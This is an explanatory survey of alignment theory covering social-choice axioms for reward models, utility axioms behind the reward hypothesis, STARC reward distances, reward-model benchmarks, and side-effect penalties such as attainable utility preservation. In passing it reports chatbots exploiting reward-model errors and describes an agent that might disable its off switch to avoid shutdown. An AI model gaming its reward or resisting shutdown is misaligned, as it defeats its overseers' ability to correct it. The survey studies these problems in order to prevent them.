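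The guarantee depends on how the developers measure closeness. It also assumes that a slight change in a response changes people's preferences only slightly, so that they split almost evenly between near-duplicates. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are close in wording, but a doctor would not be indifferent between them. The weights also would not change the winner in the five-person example. Even if B and C share the weight that A has alone, B still comes first, because everyone prefers B to C.

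### Training that overrides a unanimous preference

So far, each response could have any score. But a real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it computes each score from the response's features. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features and each person's preferences also follow some weighted sum. They call this *linear social choice*. A linear reward can't produce every ranking. For example, if three responses differ in only one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, it can rank them in ascending or descending order of that feature but can't put the middle one first.

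Ge and colleagues test training methods against Pareto optimality and a second axiom, *pairwise majority consistency*. Under this axiom, if the majority preferences for all pairs fit together into one ranking, and the reward model can produce that ranking, then it must do so. The Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality, because an option that everyone prefers to another gets more points from every person. But it violates majority consistency in the five-person example, where the majority ranking is A-B-C.

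With a linear reward, training can violate both axioms. Ge and colleagues prove this for a broad class of convex losses, meaning that the penalty for an error grows at a steady or increasing rate as the error gets larger. Bradley-Terry-Luce training belongs to this class. Their construction starts with three responses, here with features called detail and warmth:

| Response | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
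| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |

Three people like both features and care twice as much about warmth as about detail, so they rank P-Q-R. Two people dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank R-Q-P. The best fit puts Q's score exactly halfway between the other two. A weight on detail alone is enough to do that, so the trained model has a weight of about 0.27 on detail and 0 on warmth.

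We next add a near-copy of each response. The copies of P and Q each have 0.01 less detail. The copy of R, called R′, has 0.01 less detail and 0.01 more warmth. All five people prefer R′ to R, the first three because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the other two because they prefer less detail.

R and R′ are so similar that comparing them has almost no effect on the best weights, which depend almost entirely on the larger differences among P, Q and R. The weights stay close to 0.27 and 0, so the model prefers R for its extra detail even though everyone prefers R′. This also violates majority consistency, because a linear reward with the first three people's weights would have matched the majority ranking.

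The violation in this example is harmless, since the two responses are almost the same and their scores differ by less than 0.003. The theorem shows that convex losses can't guarantee Pareto optimality for linear rewards, but not how often violations occur or how much they matter.

Ge and colleagues also give a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can put there without overriding a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods.

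### Richer models and better data

Rewards more flexible than linear ones can also fail. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that training can violate Pareto optimality when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more.

The counterexamples get larger as the model gets more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model can handle any particular counterexample, but it will fail on a larger one. Only a model that can set each response's score independently avoids them all, and such a model can't score a new response.

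Hollender and Kraiczy compare the problem to a limited budget. When people disagree about a pair, training penalises a large gap between the two scores, because the model would then be confidently wrong about some people's judgements. This limits the size of the weights. The limited weight goes to the differences that appear most often or are largest, and a small difference that everyone agrees about may get too little.

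Changing the data can help. Each comparison has a direction (the mix of features in which the two responses differ) and a length (how much they differ). Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, training a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two people have different preferences. Suppose the trained weights gave a lower reward to a change that everyone likes. Turning the weights towards that change, without making them larger overall, would bring them closer to every person's own weights. With evenly spread data, this would improve the fit for every person, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

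Both conditions matter. Bradley-Terry-Luce training can still violate the axiom when the directions are covered evenly but the lengths differ. Developers can rescale the lengths to be equal, which would give the comparison of R with R′ as much influence as the comparison of P with R. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new data, especially with hundreds of features. Majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold.

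Large groups of annotators rarely agree on anything, which may make Pareto optimality seem unimportant. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest applying it to principles instead of people. If a company scores two responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one is better on all three, a reward model that ranks the other higher is clearly wrong.

### How often reward models break the axioms

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured violations on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project that uses AI to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 elections at a time and described each statement by 768 features from a text-embedding model.

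The researchers compared linear Bradley-Terry-Luce training with their own method, which searches for feature weights that correctly rank every unanimous pair and as many majority pairs as possible. Each statement's score can deviate from the weighted sum where necessary, but the method penalizes these deviations and the pairs that the weights alone rank incorrectly. A new statement has no fitted deviation, so the researchers evaluated only the weights.

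Bradley-Terry-Luce training reversed 2.24% of unanimous pairs, and the new method reversed 0.44%. About a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so these percentages correspond to roughly 17 and 3 out of 750 unanimous pairs. For unanimous and majority pairs together, Bradley-Terry-Luce training reversed 17.51% and the new method reversed 1.39%.

These figures measure how well each method fits its training data, because Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same pairs they used for fitting and describe no held-out test. Four statements have three independent differences between them, so 500 elections have 1,500. A linear reward on 768 features has 768 weights and can generally get 768 of those differences right, whatever people answered. A low violation rate may therefore reflect the number of weights more than anything the model has learned about people's preferences.

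Results with fewer features support this suspicion:

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry-Luce | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method | All pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry-Luce | All pairs reversed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34% | 9.26% | 25.71% | 23.48% |
| 500 | 3.34% | 5.07% | 20.50% | 13.31% |
| 768 | 2.24% | 0.44% | 17.51% | 1.39% |

With 150 features, both methods reverse about a quarter of all pairs, and Bradley-Terry-Luce training does slightly better on the unanimous ones. It also does better on unanimous pairs with 200, 250 and 500 features. So in the 500-election tests, the new method does better on Pareto optimality only with the full set of features, where overfitting is easiest.

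The comparison may also be unfair to Bradley-Terry-Luce training. Nasipuri and colleagues stopped its fitting after at most 100 steps and kept every weight between −1 and 1. Their method needs score gaps of only 0.00001, so the limit on weights hardly affects it. Bradley-Terry-Luce training needs a gap of about 1.4 to represent a four-to-one preference, and the limit may have prevented gaps that large. The new method is also designed directly for agreement with the majority, whereas Bradley-Terry-Luce training sometimes gives the minority's choice the higher score on a three-to-two split because of how the two statements did in comparisons with other statements.

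The data show that a linear reward can override unanimous preferences between real statements, not only between the near-copies used in the proofs. To estimate how often this would happen in practice, researchers would need to fit the weights on some elections and count the violations in others.

### From the reward model to the policy

Halpern and colleagues warn that even if a reward model satisfies an axiom, the policy trained on it, which is the chatbot people use, may not.

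One reason is the penalty for moving away from the starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the response's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose everyone prefers one response to another, and the reward model scores it one point higher. If the chatbot was originally ten times as likely to give the worse response and β is 1, after training it will still give the worse response almost four times as often as the better one.

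Whether this violates Pareto optimality depends on how one extends the axiom to policies. The better response has become more likely relative to the worse one. That is enough if the axiom requires only such an increase, but not if it requires the chatbot to give the better response more often than the worse one.

A weaker penalty creates a different problem by magnifying small differences in score. In the five-person example, B scores about 0.3 higher than A. If the two were equally likely at first, B becomes about 1.4 times as likely as A when β is 1. When β is 10, B becomes about 21 times as likely, so the chatbot almost never gives A, the answer that most people prefer.

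*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the single score. It trains the policy so that, against any other policy, its responses win at least half of the comparisons on average. If we ignore the penalty, the trained policy always gives A in the five-person example, because A beats each of the others. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy randomizes among responses. An axiom about comparisons between policies then applies directly to the responses users see, but only if training comes close to its target.

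### Whether the majority should win

Majority consistency requires A to win in the five-person example, even though two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a broadly acceptable compromise, and broad acceptability is a good reason to prefer it for a chatbot that serves everyone. The usual objection is that the Borda count favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

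Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable in their setting. If 51% of people want one set of feature weights and 49% want another, majority consistency requires the reward model to adopt the first set completely, and to switch to the second if the shares are reversed. A mixture would often be more reasonable and depend less on which annotators the company happened to hire.

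However, B wins only because C is on the list. Under the Borda count, whoever chooses the candidate responses can influence the result, and in AI training the chatbot itself usually generates the candidates. The case for B as a compromise is strong if C is a real alternative and people's rankings of it show something about how they see A and B, but weak if C is just a paraphrase.

Neither the Borda count nor majority rule takes account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose that leaving it out makes 80% of users better off by 1 unit and 20% worse off by 10. Users lose 1.2 units on average, but four out of five comparisons favour leaving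 it out. With only two options, both rules give the same result, which here is to leave it out.

Rankings of more options provide some information about strength of preference, as Maskin argues, but the Borda count may not use it well. Halpern and colleagues compare methods by their *distortion*, the factor by which a policy can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction in the worst case. They find that when people's choices closely follow their preferences, Bradley-Terry-Luce training without the penalty has at least about twice the distortion of Nash learning, whose distortion is about the lowest that any method can achieve from such comparisons. This counts against the Borda count for someone who wants protection against the worst case, though typical cases may be quite different.

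Developers can also collect better information, for example by asking each annotator for several comparisons or recording how long they take to decide. Sometimes developers don't need to combine the judgements at all. Unlike an election, which has to fill a single seat, a chatbot can use a formal tone with one person and a friendly tone with another. But decisions that affect other people, such as which dangerous requests to refuse, need one rule for everyone, and the company should be able to explain its choice to people who would have preferred a different rule.

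## Representing and comparing reward functions

So far, a reward has been a single score for a finished response. An agent that works in many steps, such as a robot or a coding agent, can instead get a reward at every step. A *reward function* sets these rewards, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, often a little below 1.

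Researchers have used axioms to work out which goals a reward function can express and how far apart two reward functions are.

### From preferences to utilities

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which conditions a goal must meet for this to be true, starting from a theorem about gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

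Write A ≽ B when someone likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B, and A ~ B when they like both equally. The gamble pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. (Some philosophers and economists reject this.)
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third option into both gambles doesn't change which is better.
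- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p for which pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if every outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The proof constructs utilities by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees that there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated gamble with its equivalent, so each gamble reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst.

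### When a reward for each step is enough

For an agent, an outcome is a whole history of what it observed and did. The theorem gives each history a utility, and the reward for a step can be the resulting change in utility. This makes the reward hypothesis almost trivially true, but the reward may depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues asked when the reward can depend on the latest step alone.

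Their answer is a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a step, and let A and B be two ways in which things could continue afterwards. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that putting t in front of both always multiplies the gap between them by the same factor γ(t), from 0 to 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, so this one is formally stated as indifference between two gambles. When γ(t) is 1, one gamble is a coin toss between "t, then A" and "B", and the other is a coin toss between "t, then B" and "A". Both give the same chances of t, A and B. They differ only in which continuation t delays, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to that difference.

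Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r for each step such that the utility of step t followed by history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already found three conditions, each stricter than the one before, that give simpler and simpler utilities when added to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

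| Condition | What it requires | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't affect which continuation is better | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Additivity | The past doesn't affect how much better it is, either | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics | Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), where Φ gives each state a value |

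Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to their axiom with γ(t) = 1 for every step. They also equate memorylessness with their axiom when γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. This second equivalence isn't quite right, because when γ(t) = 0, all continuations are equally good after t, even if one was better before t was added, and memorylessness forbids this.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

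Suppose a chatbot writes two paragraphs, and the user only wants the spelling to be consistently British or consistently American. The better spelling for the second paragraph depends on the first, so this goal violates memorylessness, and no reward based only on the current paragraph can express it. If the description of the current state also includes the spelling used so far, the reward can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

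Goals with a constraint are harder to repair. Suppose a delivery firm wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the chance of an accident to at most 1%. Plan A makes 10 deliveries with no risk, and plan B makes 12 with a 2% risk, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm opens that day. Plan B's overall risk is then 1%, which is allowed, and the firm can expect 6 deliveries under B but only 5 under A. It now prefers B, which violates independence. The firm's goal makes sense if a regulator has set a limit on its overall risk, though one could call the goal incoherent because the firm would want to switch back to A as soon as the coin came up "open".

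Bowling and colleagues also consider an agent that dislikes variable results. It first receives 0 or 1 at random and then picks 0 or 1 for itself. If the penalty for variance is large enough, its best plan is to pick whichever number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest recording the first result in the state. This makes the best plan expressible, but the goal also violates independence, which recording the past can't fix. With a penalty of three times the variance, a certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 2 is worth 2, while a coin toss between them is worth 1 − 3 = −2, less than either.

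A designer may also want an agent to put safety strictly ahead of everything else. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses this as an axiom called *Safety First*, under which a gamble with any chance of catastrophe, however small, is worse than every safe gamble. If some safe outcomes are better than others, no single number for catastrophe can satisfy this axiom. Suppose two safe outcomes are worth 10 and 9 and a catastrophe is worth minus one million. A gamble that yields the 10 except for a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe is worth about 9.9, so it ranks above the safe 9. A larger penalty makes such exceptions rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

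Safety First violates continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still lead to expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers that we compare in order, like letters when alphabetizing words. If Safety First holds, and continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. The agent first compares the chances of staying safe, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to agents that act in many steps.

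It is less clear whether a designer should want this. Almost every real action carries some tiny risk, and two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would almost never take ordinary reward into account. Treating small differences in risk as ties would help, but the designer would then have to decide how small a difference to ignore, which is the kind of trade-off the rule was meant to avoid.

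### What the theorems show about goals

These theorems show which goals a reward can express, but not whether anyone's goals satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues explicitly assume that they do. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, will return a reward even if the person's preferences violate additivity. That reward may describe those preferences badly.

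The results also depend on assumptions outside the list of axioms. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is better than another if its results are better from some point onwards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural choice, but only one of several. The assumption also excludes preferences about what an agent would do in situations it never reaches, which may matter a lot to an auditor looking for hidden objectives.

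The result can also depend on which cases an axiom covers. Many training methods add an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the agent's choices random. If independence applies to the agent's own random choices, a mixture of two equally good actions can't be better than either one, so the bonus violates independence. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness in the environment, and its axioms then imply an entropy bonus.

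A designer whose goal violates one of the axioms can specify it in another way. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of writing down an objective, including logical formulas and rewards that depend on a simple memory. They found that many can express tasks that others can't, but that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. This is a good reason to keep using ordinary rewards where they fit.

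### Why plain numerical distance misleads

Suppose a developer has trained a reward function and wants to know how close it is to the true one. The obvious method is to compare the two number by number. The following example shows why that fails. An agent goes from Start to End by way of either A or B, with γ = 0.9:

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 0 | −11 | 0 |
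| A to End | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Start to B | 4 | 29 | 4 |
| B to End | 0 | −50 | 0 |
| *Total by way of A* | 9 | −11 | 3.6 |
| *Total by way of B* | 4 | −16 | 4 |

The shaped reward comes from *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. Here Φ is 20 for Start, 10 for A, 50 for B and 0 for End. Every reward in the table changes, but both totals fall by 20. Entering A adds 0.9 × 10, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10, discounted to 0.9 × 10, so the two cancel. Only Φ(Start) doesn't cancel, and it is subtracted from every policy's total.

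The altered reward differs from the true one in a single number, but that reverses the ranking of the two routes. It is still closer to the true reward than the harmless shaped reward is, with a Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) of 6 compared with 58.

### How STARC compares rewards

*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that avoid this problem. These distances rely on an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. A STARC distance removes these differences before measuring how far apart the two functions are.

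1. *Standardize.* One way is to choose any fixed policy and let V(s) be the total it can expect from state s. Then replace each reward with its average over the possible next states of R − V(current state) + γV(next state). In the example, take a policy that tosses a coin at Start. Under the true reward, V is 6.5 at Start, 10 at A and 0 at B. The move to A becomes 0 − 6.5 + 9 = 2.5, the move to B becomes 4 − 6.5 + 0 = −2.5, and the other two become 0. The shaped reward gives exactly the same four numbers. The altered reward gives −0.2 for the move to A and 0.2 for the move to B.
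2. *Normalize.* Divide by the overall size of the standardized reward, so that scale doesn't matter. The true and shaped rewards become 0.71 and −0.71, and the altered reward becomes −0.71 and 0.71.
3. *Compare.* Measure the ordinary distance between the results. It is 0 for the shaped reward and 2, the maximum, for the altered one.

Skalse and colleagues prove two guarantees about such distances. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ another reward, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under each. Suppose training on R₂ replaces π₁ with a policy π₂ that does at least as well under R₂, so that J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). The *regret* is the resulting drop in expected true reward, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), divided by the gap in J₁ between the best and worst policies under R₁.

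A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that this share is never more than U × d(R₁, R₂), so a small distance rules out a large loss. It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some such pair of policies has a regret of at least L × d(R₁, R₂), so a large distance means that a large loss is possible. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom for preferences.) All STARC distances are sound and complete.

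Any two distances that are both sound and complete also agree up to constant factors. If d is complete with constant L, some pair of policies has a regret of at least L × d. If d′ is sound with constant U′, that regret is at most U′ × d′. So d is at most U′/L times d′, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. This is a loose uniqueness theorem, because it determines a family of distances rather than a single one.

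### What the guarantee leaves open

If the constant U is 20, any distance above 0.05 is compatible with the worst possible result, because the bound on regret then exceeds 100%. Two STARC distances can also rank two learned rewards differently by how close they are to the true one.

Skalse and colleagues therefore tested different versions on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, measuring how strongly each distance correlated with the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.856 for the STARC version above and 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. It was 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that removes shaping but ignores how the environment works.

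Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, the distance between a reward and a shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate from samples was 0.90. For the exact opposite reward, the estimate was 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, but a developer couldn't use them in the bound. STARC can also be slow to compute. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that finding V takes substantially more computation than the sampling EPIC needs.

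The standard itself is also debatable. STARC measures worst-case regret as a share of the possible range. If the altered reward in the example were the true one, an agent following the original would lose only 0.4, but the distance would still be 2, because 0.4 is the whole difference between the two routes. Someone who doesn't care about a loss of 0.4 would want a different measure.

A larger obstacle is that the developer needs the true reward for the comparison. Where it exists, as in a simulated benchmark, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances because they don't require training a policy. For human values, it doesn't exist in usable form. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that inferring it from behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because many rewards fit the same behaviour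 and every practical model of how people act on their preferences is partly wrong. A distance between two learned rewards can still show that they would lead to different behaviour, but not which is better. Theorists can also use STARC, as Skalse and Abate do, to prove how far wrong a learning method could go.

Even with a known reward, distance may not predict how well training goes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward for simulated robots. On two sets of tasks, the rank correlations between a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward and the resulting score were −0.08 and +0.08. This isn't a direct test of STARC, because EPIC lacks STARC's guarantees and the estimates used only situations that a competent policy visits. But research on chatbots shows that the choice of distance isn't the only cause of the problem.

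### Benchmarks for reward models

Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the reward model puts the better response first. In *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), the model usually has to find the one correct response among four. The benchmark's 1,865 prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in practice. One use of a reward model is *best-of-N selection*, in which the model scores several responses and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Across 113 reward models, with 16 responses per prompt, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N performance on seven other tests. This is good evidence of predictive validity, but the reward models ranged from weak to strong, and the correlation among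 the best ones alone could be lower.

The benchmark was much less predictive of training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO, a *policy-gradient* method, meaning it repeatedly makes responses with above-average scores more likely. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all did about equally well. Some of the top scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the chatbot. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the reward model as it is.

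Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model with perfect pairwise accuracy is always optimal for it. Training also depends on the gaps between scores, because a policy is judged by its average score over the responses it might give. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 1. The model orders the responses correctly, but it gives a higher score to a policy that picks the best or worst response with equal probability (0.5) than to one that always gives the middle response (0.1). The true values of these policies are 0.5 and 0.9.

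### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In a simplified model of policy-gradient training, the push on each response is its current probability multiplied by the difference between its reward-model score and the average score. If all the chatbot's likely responses have almost the same score, every push is tiny and the chatbot hardly changes. This can happen even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

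*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for language models. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores across the chatbot's own responses. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Since the variance depends on which responses the chatbot tends to give, the best reward model for one chatbot may be a poor one for another.

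They tested this on a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the true reward. They trained five ordinary reward models and made a sixth by greatly shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores while keeping its ranking of responses. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own responses.

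The experiment confirms that a chatbot can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, but it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. Among the five ordinary reward models, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the chatbot's own responses, without exception, so only the flattened model separates the two properties. With six data points, a correlation of about 0.8 can also arise by chance one time in twenty. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

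### Reward errors that help

A wrong score can even speed up learning if it keeps a chatbot from getting stuck on mediocre responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies how chatbots get stuck this way. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.62. The training push on a response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best response and 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one, so the mediocre response becomes far more likely than the best one. Once its probability is near 1, the average is near 0.8 and the pushes almost vanish.

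Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, so the push on the best response is about 0.020 and that on the mediocre one is slightly negative. Training then goes straight to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a single prompt, exact calculations and responses that don't influence one another's probabilities.

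The same effect appeared in real training. When a small model had to follow two instructions at once, one much easier than the other, giving half credit for following just one sometimes taught it only the easy one. Rewarding only full success could teach it both. The reverse also happened in some cases, so the result doesn't support a general rule against partial credit.

Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response the chatbot almost never gives, make little difference. Shang and colleagues used this analysis to improve the accuracy measure so that it doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse responses all score below the chatbot's average, since training won't make them more likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using a reward model as the stand-in for the truth. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy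 did, but its correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative, and there is still no low-compute test that reliably predicts which reward model will train a chatbot best.

### When a guarantee and a training result disagree

In the example of the mediocre response, the faulty reward does terribly on worst-case regret. It gives the mediocre response and the bad ones the same score, so switching from always giving the mediocre response to always giving a bad one doesn't lower the faulty reward. That switch would lower the true reward by 1.8 out of a possible range of 2, or 90%. Yet training on the faulty reward finds the best response sooner. Both results are correct, because training from this starting point never makes the switch that causes the 90% loss.

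The true reward has a perfect guarantee because its distance from itself is 0, but training on it can still be slower than training on a learned reward model. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward for the first couple of passes through the prompts. Soundness limits how much harm a change can do if it raises the score, but it doesn't determine how quickly training finds such a change.

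The advantage didn't last when training went on longer. The gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell as the chatbot exploited their errors. A developer who plans a short run from a known starting model will learn more from a small trial run than from measuring the distance between reward functions. The worst case matters more when others will use the reward with different models or optimize it much harder, since they may reach policies very different from any in the trial.

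## Measuring an AI system's side effects

Developers who can't tell how far a learned reward is from the true one can still try to limit the damage an agent does while pursuing the learned reward. An *impact measure* is a penalty that discourages large side effects without requiring a list of bad ones. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. If the reward doesn't account for the vase, knocking it over doesn't reduce the robot's reward. The developers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains lamps, cables and a cat, and they will probably forget something.

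Researchers who worked on impact measures disagreed about what impact meant. It could be how much the world changes, how hard the change is to undo, or how much the change matters to somebody.

### Two ways to measure impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

task reward − β × d(current state; comparison state)

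Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and β is the weight of the penalty. A large enough task reward can deliberately outweigh the penalty, because some tasks can't be done without side effects.

Their measure builds on *reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise it is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount factor of at most 1.

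A simple penalty would be 1 − R(current state; comparison state), which measures how hard it is to get back. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as getting back becomes impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of access over all states s:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(comparison state; s) − R(current state; s), 0)

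Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change, so there are four states. From the state with both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. If γ is 1, breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals instead of states. They supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total reward the agent can expect under auxiliary function i if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty in *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is

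Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s). Scale(s) is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the result.

The argument for using random goals to measure side effects is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. A robot that wrecks a machine makes the factory less useful for almost any purpose, probably including the one the robot's designers failed to specify.

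Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. The penalty on gains is meant to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent expects people to shut it down, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalizing gains can also discourage changes people want.

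### Choosing a weight and a set of goals

Suppose a robot can earn 5 on a path that breaks a vase or 4 on a detour. Breaking the vase changes its ability to reach other goals by 5 on average, and the detour changes it by 0.5. Leaving out the scaling, the scores are:

| Penalty weight | Path that breaks the vase | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4 − 0.05 = 3.95 |

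The robot takes the detour when the weight is 0.5 and breaks the vase when it is 0.1. Its choice changes at a weight of 2/9, or about 0.22.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. If doing nothing scores 0, this robot stays put until the weight falls below 8 and then takes the detour, so a developer who stops there never sees it break a vase.

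The procedure fails if the auxiliary goals don't reflect the harm. Suppose a third path crosses a flower bed and also earns 5, but changes the robot's abilities by only 0.2 because few of the goals involve flowers. Its score of 5 − 0.2w is higher than the detour's 4 − 0.5w for every weight w, so the robot will never take the detour.

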